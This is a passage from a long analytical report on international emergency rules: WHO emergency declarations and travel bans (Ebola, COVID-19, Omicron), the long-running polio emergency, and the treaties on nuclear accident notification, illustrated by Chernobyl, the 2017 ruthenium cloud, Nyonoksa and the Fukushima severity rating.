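Tedros overstated his case. A travel ban does reduce the chance that an infected person arrives, and the checks on departing passengers that the WHO recommended can't catch somebody who has no symptoms yet. The traveller who tested positive in Nigeria in October apparently had none when she left Uganda. His better argument was that a ban was out of proportion to the risk. During the West African epidemic, Ebola spread within the United States only twice, both times to health workers caring for the same traveller,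 and in June 2026 the CDC still rated the risk to the American public as low. Neighbouring countries have a different reason not to close their borders. Uganda's border with the DRC runs for several hundred miles and has many footpaths, so closing the official crossings mostly means that nobody takes the temperature of the people who cross.

### What governments did in earlier outbreaks

The 2026 bans had a precedent in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The Stocking panel, which reviewed the WHO's response, found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for.

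Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, used data on the 2009 influenza pandemic in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2017) and traced many of the trade and travel barriers governments imposed to politics at home. Democracies with weak health systems were especially likely to impose them. Voters in these countries expect protection, and a government whose hospitals can't cope can still close the border quickly. In *Provoking Barriers* (2017), on West African Ebola, she argued that a declaration can prompt restrictions because the public learns from it that the danger is international.

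The 2026 bans fit the second argument better than the first. The United States and Canada have strong health systems and imposed bans anyway, while Kenya and Zambia, with weaker ones, chose screening. The timing only loosely supports the idea that the declaration provoked barriers. The American government announced its ban a day after the declaration and three days after the DRC and Uganda announced the outbreak. At least six Americans had probably been exposed to the virus by then, so the government might have acted that week even without a PHEIC.

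COVID-19 was the largest test. Tedros advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020, and the United States announced a ban on most foreigners coming from China the next day. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly interfered with traffic. By late April, the UN's tourism agency had found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked, and 45 per cent of them had closed their borders to tourists completely or in part.

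Some travel restrictions worked, within limits. In *Science* in 2020, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that Wuhan's closure cut the number of cases exported from China by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. But they also estimated that even a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from mainland China would change the epidemic's course only modestly unless people also halved transmission within their communities. Travel bans mostly delay an epidemic's spread, and many governments made little use of the delay in February 2020.

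### Omicron and the cost of reporting

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a new, heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO named Omicron the next day. Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries within hours, and the United States soon barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region. By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures against the variant.

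Scientists had found the variant in southern Africa, but it was already present elsewhere. Dutch researchers later identified it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. The United States left Belgium off its travel ban list even though Belgium confirmed a case on 26 November, while the list included several southern African countries that had not reported any. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing viruses. Britain dropped its list in mid-December and the United States ended its ban on 31 December, by which time Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries.

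Bans imposed on countries that report outbreaks can discourage reporting. Suppose a health minister learns of a strange cluster of illness that has a one in five chance of becoming a serious outbreak. If she reports it, other countries impose bans that cost her economy 10 million, and foreign help stops the outbreak early. If she says nothing, there is a four in five chance that the cluster dies out and costs nothing. Otherwise the outbreak grows, other countries impose their bans anyway, and her country also suffers the damage from the larger outbreak. Silence therefore costs her country, on average, a fifth of the sum of 10 million and that damage, so reporting is cheaper only if the damage would exceed 40 million. Without the bans, reporting would always be cheaper. Her calculation ignores the harm to other countries.

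Officials made the same argument in 2026. Diana Atwine, the senior civil servant in Uganda's health ministry, said that blanket bans undermine confidence in countries that report openly (The Standard, *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*). Tedros warned that bans could discourage transparency (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). Uganda had just closed its border with the DRC, which had also reported openly.

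There is less direct evidence that bans deter governments from reporting outbreaks. Uganda and the DRC reported promptly in 2026, four and a half years after the bans on South Africa. Reporting may also be getting harder to avoid, because laboratories share sequences and foreign doctors notice sick travellers. But a government that successfully hid a small outbreak would leave no record of it, so researchers can't count how often this happens.

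### What a declaration can achieve

Supporters of declarations usually credit them with raising money, speeding up research and getting the attention of ministers. They often cite the Kivu epidemic. A week after the declaration of July 2019, the World Bank announced up to $300 million. But Britain had pledged up to £50 million two days before the declaration, when the first case in Goma had alarmed donors. The Goma case prompted both the declaration and some of the money, so the timing of the pledges can't show how much the declaration added.

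The 2026 response is also hard to attribute to the declaration. The WHO's advisers met to rank vaccine candidates on 19 May, two days after the declaration, and nearly 100 organisations had joined the response by November. But an epidemic with thousands of deaths would have attracted many of them without a declaration. The declaration also did not automatically bring funding for research. Days later, the non-profit developing the leading vaccine candidate was still trying to raise money for it.

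A fair test would compare similar outbreaks with and without a declaration, but there are few such pairs. Directors-General declare emergencies over the worse outbreaks, which attract more money and kill more people, so a simple comparison could make declarations look either useful or harmful. The closest to a counterexample is the 2016 yellow fever outbreak, when the committee advised against a declaration but the WHO and its partners still vaccinated about 30 million people in Angola and the DRC. They had a licensed vaccine and could reach the affected cities, while responders in Ituri ten years later had neither advantage.

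## Why has polio been a global emergency since 2014?

The polio emergency has lasted longer than the other eight PHEICs put together. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, declared it on 5 May 2014. Wild poliovirus paralysed 359 people that year and 52 in 2025. The emergency has stayed in place while cases fell because the virus still crosses borders and because the Emergency Committee treats the PHEIC as a tool for eradicating polio, which leaves no obvious point to end it before eradication.

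### The declaration

Poliovirus spreads mainly through human faeces that get into food or water, and it paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects. In 1988, governments set out to eradicate it, and by 2012 it had almost stopped crossing borders.

WHO (2014) reported that this progress had reversed. When the committee met on 28 and 29 April 2014, the virus was circulating in ten countries, and at the end of 2013 international spread had accounted for 60 per cent of cases. Between January and April 2014, when polio normally spreads least, the virus had travelled from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. The high-transmission season was about to begin, and several countries that had eliminated polio were now at war and would have struggled to contain a new outbreak. The committee advised unanimously that the conditions for a PHEIC had been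 met.

The committee concluded that the 2014 outbreak was "extraordinary" by comparing it with the two previous years and warning that the world might fail to eradicate polio. A few hundred cases of a familiar disease are not obviously extraordinary, and the committee judged the outbreak more by the threat to the goal of eradication than by the harm the virus was doing.

Chan's recommendations were more demanding than those in most PHEICs. Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, which were exporting the virus, were to declare a national emergency at the level of head of state or government. They were also to ensure that all residents, and visitors staying over four weeks, were vaccinated before travelling abroad and carried a certificate to prove it. The other seven countries were also to declare a national emergency, but they only had to encourage vaccination before travel. Under this approach, the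 country with the disease checks its own travellers and other countries keep their borders open, which is close to the reverse of the travel bans that followed the Ebola declaration of 2026.

Chan asked the committee to reassess the situation in three months. It had met 46 times by the end of September 2026.

### Fewer cases, same status

The table sets the number of people whom wild poliovirus paralysed each year beside what the committee concluded about the PHEIC.

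| Year | Wild-virus cases | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 | Conditions for a PHEIC met |
| 2020 | 140 | Keep it, because the situation is "extraordinary" |
| 2021 | 6 | Keep it, though its length is a concern |
| 2022 | 30 | Keep it, and explore alternatives "in the future" |
| 2023 | 12 | Keep it, since ending it is "too early" |
| 2024 | 99 | Keep it |
| 2025 | 52 | Keep it, but it is not a pandemic emergency |
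| 2026, to November | At least 12 | Keep it |

The 2026 figure is the sum of nine cases in Pakistan, reported in Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026), and three in Afghanistan that the WHO had counted by August. The true total may be higher, as the 2025 count also rose late. It was 40 when the committee met in January 2026, but border closures had stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Islamabad since October.

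Counts of paralysed patients also miss most infections. One infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 52 cases imply roughly 10,000 infected people. Laboratories found wild virus in 741 samples, mostly of sewage, in 2024 and in 673 in 2025, a fall of 9 per cent, while cases fell by almost half. An audit in Karachi found that vaccinators were missing more children than the programme's own data indicated. The 2026 fall looks more reliable, since Pakistan had only 57 positive samples by the committee's 45th meeting, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). Even so, the committee warned against treating the decline as proof that the vaccination campaigns were good enough to eradicate the virus.

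The PHEIC now also covers polio caused by viruses derived from the oral vaccine. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can circulate where few children are immune and mutate until it causes paralysis again. The committee began reviewing these vaccine-derived viruses at its seventh meeting, in November 2015. The following spring, countries stopped using the part of the oral vaccine that protects against type 2 polio, because that part was causing most of the outbreaks. Young children's immunity to type 2 has declined since, and the outbreaks have continued. WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 463 vaccine-derived cases in 2024 and 202 in 2025, nearly five times and about four times the number of wild-virus cases in those years. Most of the 2025 vaccine-derived cases were in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Yemen.

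The emergency has spread to more countries as wild polio has retreated. The recommendations for infected states applied to ten countries in 2014 and to 30 countries and territories, including Britain and Poland, by the end of 2025. Some of these had found the virus only in sewage.

At its 46th meeting, on 30 September 2026, the committee kept polio's status unchanged for travellers. *Polio* (2026), a page on the British travel-health site TravelHealthPro, was updated after the WHO published the committee's statement on 13 November and still lists polio as a PHEIC. It also records a change of status for 21 countries and territories, including Australia, Indonesia and Kenya, which may alter the vaccination advice for people travelling there.

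### A temporary measure without a last day

The regulations appear to rule out a permanent emergency, because an emergency must be an extraordinary event and temporary recommendations can't outlast the second World Health Assembly after it is declared. Chan declared the polio emergency two weeks before the May 2014 Assembly, so on a strict reading her recommendations had to end with the May 2015 Assembly.

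The WHO's temporary recommendations on polio are still in force more than eleven years later. Renewing them for this long is defensible only if each renewal counts as a new determination of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which restarts the time limit on the recommendations. The WHO's wording fits that reading, since on 1 March 2026 Director-General Tedros "determined that the poliovirus situation continues to constitute" a PHEIC. But if renewal restarts the time limit, a Director-General can avoid the limit indefinitely by continuing to renew.

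The WHO may even have missed the three-month deadline for renewing its recommendations. Those that Tedros extended on 1 March 2026 were due to lapse at the start of June. *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026), a page of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, dates the next extension to May. Daily Pakistan dates it to 21 August, and the WHO did not announce the committee's conclusions until 25 August. If the August date is right, the recommendations had no legal basis for more than eleven weeks, though Pakistan presumably kept checking travellers' certificates.

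The event has also broadened since Chan declared "the international spread of wild poliovirus in 2014" an emergency. Twelve years later, the emergency covers every type of circulating poliovirus, wherever it came from. A committee asked about a subject this broad will nearly always find some international spread.

The committee has struggled with the word "extraordinary" for years. By its 23rd meeting, in late 2019, it was acknowledging "concerns regarding the lengthy duration" of the PHEIC, according to WHO. It repeated almost the same sentence in WHO (2022) and in WHO's *Statement of the thirty-third Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022). Each time, it recommended a three-month extension because it saw good reason to wait a little longer, not because it had decided the concerns were wrong. In November 2022, the reason was that the virus had reached southern Africa.

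Individual countries leave the polio recommendations under fairly precise rules, but there are no such rules for ending the PHEIC as a whole. A country normally stops counting as infected 12 months after the last detection, plus one month for testing and reporting. It then stays on a watch list for another 12 months, after which the recommendations no longer apply to it. Eighteen countries and territories were on the list at the start of 2026, and countries regularly complete this process. The PHEIC itself ends when the Director-General decides that the situation no longer meets the definition. Since a single exported virus is enough to argue that it still does, eradication has become the practical test for ending the emergency.

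The target date for eradication also keeps moving. In August 2023 the programme aimed to wipe out the wild virus and stop type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by the end of that year. By January 2026 it aimed to interrupt the wild virus in 2026 and the type 2 outbreaks by 2028, with certification to follow. If the emergency continues until certification, it will have lasted about fifteen years.

### How COVID-19 and mpox ended

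Three emergency committees met within eight days in May 2023 and came to different conclusions. The polio committee met on 3 May and kept its PHEIC. The COVID-19 committee met the next day and advised that the emergency could end, and Tedros ended it on 5 May. The mpox committee met on 10 May, and Tedros ended that emergency on 11 May.

COVID-19 was still by far the most dangerous of the three. When Tedros ended the emergency, he said the disease had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, or about 480 people a day. The committee relied on the fall in deaths and intensive care admissions, and on the fact that most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection. The members were uncertain how the virus might evolve, but judged that governments should now manage it along with other infectious diseases. In January they had said the pandemic was probably at a turning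 point and advised the WHO to prepare a way of keeping attention on the disease after the emergency. Ending the PHEIC therefore took about three months of preparation.

The polio and COVID-19 committees applied inconsistent tests. If continuing international spread is enough to sustain an emergency, COVID-19 should still be one, because the virus spreads everywhere. But if a known, persistent disease with falling numbers no longer qualifies, polio should have stopped being an emergency years ago. The best defence of treating them differently is that nobody expects to eradicate COVID-19, while polio survives in the wild in two countries and a lapse could undo decades of work. That difference is real, but the definition of a PHEIC does not mention eradication.

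Tedros issued standing recommendations for COVID-19 on 9 August 2023 and for mpox on 21 August, after both emergencies had ended. Standing recommendations are longer-lasting advice that does not require an emergency, and no Director-General had used them before. ASIL Insights (2024), published by the American Society of International Law, explains that either the Director-General or a member state can propose them. The mpox recommendations asked governments to keep national plans, continue reporting cases and avoid special measures for travellers. They initially ran for a year.

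Tedros declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, while the standing recommendations were still in force, which shows that ending an emergency is reversible. The new emergency came from a different variant spreading mainly in central Africa, so it doesn't show that he was wrong to end the first.

### For and against keeping the status

At its 36th meeting, in August 2023, the polio committee encouraged more discussion of a Review Committee that could propose standing recommendations. But it thought that removing the PHEIC "may send the wrong message at a critical juncture in polio eradication", according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. Pakistan had found only two wild cases so far that year. In 2024, wild cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan rose to 99, which makes the committee's caution look sensible, although the PHEIC did not prevent the rise.

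Supporters of keeping the status can point to three benefits.

The vaccination checks are the most concrete benefit. Travellers carry the virus between countries. In October 2025, a laboratory found wild poliovirus in Hamburg's sewage that was closely related to a strain from Kandahar, Afghanistan. Requiring a dose before departure makes such journeys less dangerous. But standing recommendations can also include proof of vaccination, so this benefit does not depend on the PHEIC.

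Political pressure is harder to replace. A head of government who has declared polio a national emergency is accountable for the response, and in January 2026 the committee praised the direct involvement of Pakistan's prime minister. But it also admitted that countries had not "consistently" followed its advice to make such declarations, which it first gave twelve years earlier.

Money is probably the strongest motive for keeping the emergency in place. The eradication programme was short of nearly 30 per cent of its funding at the start of 2026, and a donor looking for savings might take the end of the emergency as a reason to stop giving. The PHEIC did not prevent the shortfall, though no one can say how large it would have been otherwise.

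The argument against keeping the polio emergency in force is that people learn nothing new from a permanent alert. Until September 2025 a PHEIC was the highest alert a Director-General could declare, and because polio always had that status, some ministers may have learned to ignore it. When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, two other PHEICs were already in force, for polio and for Ebola in Kivu. A minister who had not needed to do anything about the polio emergency in almost six years had some excuse for treating the new one the same way.

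The advice can also become absurd when it stays in force for years. In January 2026, the Hamburg samples put Germany in the same category as Afghanistan and Pakistan. The WHO was formally asking the German chancellor or president to declare a national emergency, and airports to stop any resident without proof of polio vaccination from flying abroad, although no German had been paralysed. When no one expects one government to follow its advice, other governments can more easily ignore theirs.

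There is no good evidence, however, that repeated renewals of the emergency have weakened the response to polio. The campaign has not deteriorated steadily as the renewals accumulated. Cases fell to 22 in 2017, rose to 176 in 2019, fell to six in 2021 and rose again in 2024. These swings match changes in vaccinators' access to children more closely than they match the age of the emergency. Pakistan's army moved into North Waziristan in June 2014, which let vaccinators reach families that militants had blocked them from for two years, and cases dropped. Afghanistan has had no house-to-house vaccination since October 2024, and insecurity still kept vaccinators from about 250,000 children in one part of north-western Pakistan in 2026. The uneven record on national emergency declarations could be a sign of fatigue, but the committee did not say that compliance had worsened over time, and some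 governments may never have intended to comply.

The people who decide also face lopsided risks. If Tedros renews the emergency unnecessarily, the result is another committee meeting and some inconvenience for travellers, mostly Pakistanis and Afghans. If he ends it and polio returns to a polio-free country, critics will blame him, whether or not the PHEIC would have made a difference. A rule written in 2014 could have removed that choice, for instance by moving polio to standing recommendations after two years without a wild-virus case outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Nobody wrote one, and each three-month extension has looked reasonable on its own.

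## Who must report a nuclear accident?

The state where a nuclear accident happens must report it, but only if that state finds that radioactivity could cross a border and affect safety in another country. No international official can decide this for the state, whereas the WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency over a government's objection. One advantage of the nuclear system over the WHO's is that foreign laboratories can measure radioactive material that drifts across borders.

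### Chernobyl, seen from Sweden

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no other country. Radiation began to rise at some Swedish measuring stations on 27 April, but the authorities learned of it only at about 10 a.m. on 28 April, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). At Forsmark, a nuclear plant on Sweden's Baltic coast, the gate monitors had sounded an alarm when employees who had walked across open ground were leaving. The managers suspected their own plant was the source and evacuated everyone not needed to run it.

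However, the readings inside Forsmark's reactor buildings were normal, and a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also reported abnormal radiation. So did Finland and Denmark. The defence research institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15. It ran a network of very sensitive air samplers, built to check that other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. Its scientists analysed a filter from Stockholm and saw from the proportions of different radioactive substances that they had come from a reactor. Calculations of where the air had been on previous days ruled out every Swedish reactor and left several Soviet sites as possible sources, including Chernobyl. The scientists reported this at about one o'clock.

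The Swedish embassy in Moscow then asked the Soviet authorities about an accident. They denied it, and did so again that afternoon, according to Kyiv Post, which interviewed Persson, a Swedish meteorologist who worked on the case. At nine in the evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newscaster read out a four-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. The newscaster said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were under way, that victims were getting help, and that the government had set up a commission, but not when the accident had happened, how much radioactivity had escaped or where it was going. A White House spokesman said that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, according to UPI (1986).

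The silence did the most harm near the reactor, where children kept drinking milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Doctors later found thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed there as children. Sweden was luckier because its outdoor grazing season had only just begun in the south. Where the grass was too contaminated, farmers kept their milk cows in sheds, which is a cheap precaution but requires someone to know about the cloud.

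### The duty to notify

Before Chernobyl, the IAEA had only guidelines on which events to report and how countries might help one another. It issued them in 1983 and 1984, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), a republished set of documents with notes by the lawyer Paul Szasz. Governments agreed two binding conventions within five months of the accident (Flakus and Johnson 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*). The Soviet Union signed both on the first day and ratified them that December, according to the IAEA. The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

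Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies the treaty to accidents at listed kinds of facility or activity that have released radioactive material or are likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities and transport. It also includes radioisotopes (radioactive forms of an element) used for medicine, industry, farming or research, or for power in spacecraft. The list does not include nuclear weapons.

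The words "likely", "may" and "could" make this a broad condition, so a government should notify before any radioactivity reaches its neighbours. But the convention does not define "radiological safety significance". If it specified a dose or a concentration in air, a neighbour could measure the level and show that the duty applied. Without such a threshold, a government that wants to stay silent can say that the release was too small to matter abroad.

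Under Article 2, the state must notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect, "forthwith", and give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. No number of hours goes with "forthwith". The state must then promptly send the details in Article 5, as far as it has them:

- the cause of the accident and how it will probably develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
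- the weather, measurements of radiation in the environment, and how the release will probably behave
- the protective measures it has taken or plans outside the site

The list includes the height of the release and the weather because neighbouring countries need them to work out where the radioactive cloud will go. It does not include a severity rating, which is assigned on the separate INES scale. Japan took a month to give the 2011 Fukushima accident its final INES level.

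Under Article 3, states "may" also report accidents outside the list, so reporting weapons accidents is voluntary. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them, and Egypt cited their promises in a declaration that the IAEA publishes with the treaty.

Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass notifications on to other states and send them the details on request. The convention has no equivalent of the WHO's power to follow up press reports, so it relies on a government to determine that its own accident meets the condition. Another state that disagrees can ask for consultations and, if these don't settle the dispute within a year, take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. That is too slow to help when a radioactive cloud can cross Europe in days, and states can opt out of arbitration and the court when they join. Uzbekistan did so in May 2025, according to the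 entry for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

### Help only on request

The second treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, Centre for International Law), covers help for a state affected by its own or another state's nuclear accident. A state that needs help "may call for" it from other states or through the IAEA. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

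The rest of the treaty removes reasons not to ask for help or give it. Foreign teams work under the overall direction of the state that asked for them. That state must protect them from arrest and lawsuits, and generally pay compensation for deaths, injuries and lost equipment, although it can opt out of some of these duties when it joins the treaty. Helpers may charge for their work. Either side can end the assistance at any time by written notice, after consulting the other.

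If the state where the accident happened doesn't ask for help, the IAEA can do very little on its territory. The agency may offer its "good offices", meaning it can volunteer as a go-between. It may also request information and collect measurements from other countries, but it can't send a team to take readings at the damaged plant. A government could therefore refuse all help and still comply fully with the Assistance Convention, even if its neighbours were in danger.

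### The ruthenium cloud

In late September and early October 2017, laboratories across Europe detected airborne ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fission that air doesn't normally contain in measurable amounts. The highest reading the IAEA collected was 0.15 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre of air, in Romania on 30 September, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a note by ASN, the French nuclear regulator. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA considered the levels far too low for the public to need protection.

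The IAEA asked 43 states in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the cloud. None reported one, so scientists had to infer the source from measurements. Masson and colleagues used about 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of deposits on the ground in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. The data came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Many of the laboratories already exchanged readings through an informal network called the Ring of Five.

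A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but the cloud contained almost nothing except ruthenium. The researchers inferred that it came from a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel and separate its elements. They ruled out a burnt medical source because the amount was too large, and they also ruled out a crashed satellite. Wind calculations traced the cloud back past Romania to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant called Mayak. The estimated release was 250 trillion becquerels.

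The cloud also contained traces of ruthenium-103, which let the scientists date the fuel. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 has one of 372 days, so the ratio of the first to the second halves about every 44 days. The measured ratio implied that the fuel had left its reactor only one and a half to two years earlier, whereas fuel normally waits about three years before reprocessing. An Italian laboratory had ordered an unusually strong source of cerium-144 for a physics experiment, and Mayak would have needed young fuel to make it.

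The dating assumed ordinary power-station fuel, which left some doubt because Mayak also has a military past. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. They analysed an air filter from Vienna for the ruthenium isotopes that do not decay, whose proportions depend on the kind of reactor and on how long the fuel was in it. Four filters from before and after the episode matched natural ruthenium. The filter from the week of the cloud differed by tens of per cent and matched end-of-life fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor, a fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses.

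On 20 November 2017 Russia's weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the usual level near Mayak. The usual level is close to zero, so this was less serious than it sounds. The next day the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied any incident, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). Rosatom later argued that such a large release would have set off alarms at the plant, and that an independent laboratory had tested 250 Mayak employees and found no excess exposure. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) formally asked for foreign scientists to take measurements at the site, which could have settled the matter, but got no positive answer, according to its *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source.

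The evidence that the cloud came from Mayak is strong, but it does not prove that Russia broke the convention. Article 1 covers reprocessing plants, but Russia could have argued that a cloud too weak to require any precautions abroad had no radiological safety significance there. The better reading is that the duty depends on what "could" happen, and nobody at the plant could have been sure in the first hours how much would reach other countries. No court or committee has had to choose between these readings, because Russia denies that there was an accident.

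### Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. Radiation rose briefly in the region. Two days later Rosatom said the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". By then four stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests had detected an event at the time and place of the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

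That network includes seven stations in Russia that sample the air for radioactive particles. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that two stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister added that sending the data was voluntary. His claim had some basis, because the test-ban treaty that provides for the network has never come into force. Two of the stations were transmitting again by 20 August.

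The IAEA asked Russia about the accident. Russia replied that the Notification Convention did not apply, because the facility was not one "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy", and that radiation had returned to its natural level (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

The convention's text doesn't support the first reason. Article 1 covers any reactor wherever it is, with no exception for military ones. *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) quotes an American official who said in October that a nuclear reaction caused the explosion while Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea bed. If he was right, the missile carried a reactor and the accident was of a listed kind. If Rosatom's description was complete, the device was more like a battery that runs on decaying isotopes, and the convention lists isotopes only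 for civilian uses and spacecraft. The legal duty therefore depended on a technical fact that only Russia knew for certain. Russia's second reason was stronger, since a release that stayed near the test site would not meet the condition even if it came from a reactor. Russia could still have given voluntary notice under Article 3, but it did not.

### Nuclear sites in a war

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was written for a government that has an accident at a plant it controls. In war, another state may control the plant. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Article 1 covers facilities of a state and of persons under its "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has jurisdiction over the plant, but Russia took control of it, so each could argue that the other had to report an accident. Ukraine no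 longer had the instruments to supply the details listed in Article 5, and Russia would have had to describe an accident at a plant it was occupying.

The IAEA worked around this by stationing its own staff at the Zaporizhzhia plant from September 2022. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, could publish what they saw without waiting for Russia or Ukraine. He could do this, for example, when the plant lost all outside power for a month in autumn 2025 and had to cool its fuel with diesel generators. IAEA staff were also at Chernobyl when a drone pierced the shelter over the destroyed reactor in February 2025, and they reported that radiation levels were normal. But the staff were there with both governments' agreement, and those at Zaporizhzhia complained of restricted access to parts of the plant.

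The IAEA had much less information in Iran. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran's regulator told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not risen, and Saudi Arabia's regulator found nothing unusual on its side of the Gulf. The Saudi readings were a weak check on Iran's report because uranium from an enrichment plant mostly settles close by, unlike the lighter, more volatile products of a reactor.

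Iran also had a military reason to say little. Before the attacks it had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and exact reports of contamination could have shown its enemies where the material was. In July it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left. Information that a government under attack shares to protect its neighbours can also help the attacker choose its next target.

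### How outside detection changes the choice

Suppose admitting an accident would cost a government 10 million in lost food exports. Concealing it would cost nothing if it stayed secret and 40 million if it were exposed, because buyers would then distrust everything else the government said. Concealment is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below one in four. Foreign monitoring stations raise that chance, and they make exposure almost certain for a large release from a reactor in Europe.

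The penalty, however, depends on proof as well as detection. In 1986 the Soviet Union admitted the accident about eleven hours after the alarm at Forsmark. By then the Swedes had a short list of sites, and the cloud was still growing. In 2017 the stations also clearly detected the ruthenium, but scientists needed months to build the case that it came from Mayak, and by then the cloud had gone and few people outside the profession cared. If exposure without proof costs the government in the example only 5 million, concealment is cheaper than admission even when foreign laboratories are certain to detect the cloud.

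## Why did Fukushima's severity rating take a month?

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Japan told the IAEA about trouble at the plant the same day, so it met its duty to notify promptly. But its nuclear regulator took a month to give the accident its final severity rating. The regulator rated it level 4 on the international scale on 12 March, level 5 on 18 March, and level 7, the highest, on 12 April, although most of the radioactivity had escaped in the first few days.

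### What the scale measures

Fukushima was rated on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990 so that journalists and the public could tell a minor fault from a disaster. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States was rated 5, and Chernobyl was rated 7.

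An officer appointed by the country where the event happened posts the INES rating, within 24 hours if possible, and may start with a provisional one. The IAEA circulates the rating but doesn't assign it. Taking part is voluntary, and the INES manual warns governments not to use the scale to decide on emergency measures. In the terms used for the flood-warning pact, INES has a condition and a deciding body but no consequence, because no treaty attaches one to any level.

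The officer scores harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and failures of safety systems, and the highest score becomes the rating. Safety failures without actual harm can't score above 3, and a badly damaged reactor core scores 5. Only a large enough release of radioactive material can raise an accident to level 7.

The unit for that amount is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion becquerels. Because some substances do more harm than others, the officer converts the amount of each into the equivalent amount of iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission.

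| Level | Name | Release, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 |

On the severity scale, one terabecquerel (TBq) of caesium-137, which stays in the soil for decades, counts as 40 TBq of iodine-131, and one of ruthenium-106 counts as six. The 250 TBq of ruthenium that drifted over Europe in 2017 would therefore count as 1,500 TBq of iodine-131, a level 5 accident like Three Mile Island. But Russia was responsible for posting the rating, and it denied that there had been an accident.

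The manual counts releases instead of doses because a good evacuation can keep doses low even when a plant is badly damaged. It also says that a provisional rating is likely to reflect what has happened so far, even if a far larger release is possible. Under these rules, a regulator who expects three reactors to melt down tomorrow has no reason to raise today's rating.

### Thirty-two days

The Japanese entries in the table come mainly from IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), which recorded what Japan reported as it arrived.

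| Date (2011) | Japanese authorities | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Report an alert, declare a nuclear emergency, evacuate people within 3 km | The IAEA offers help |
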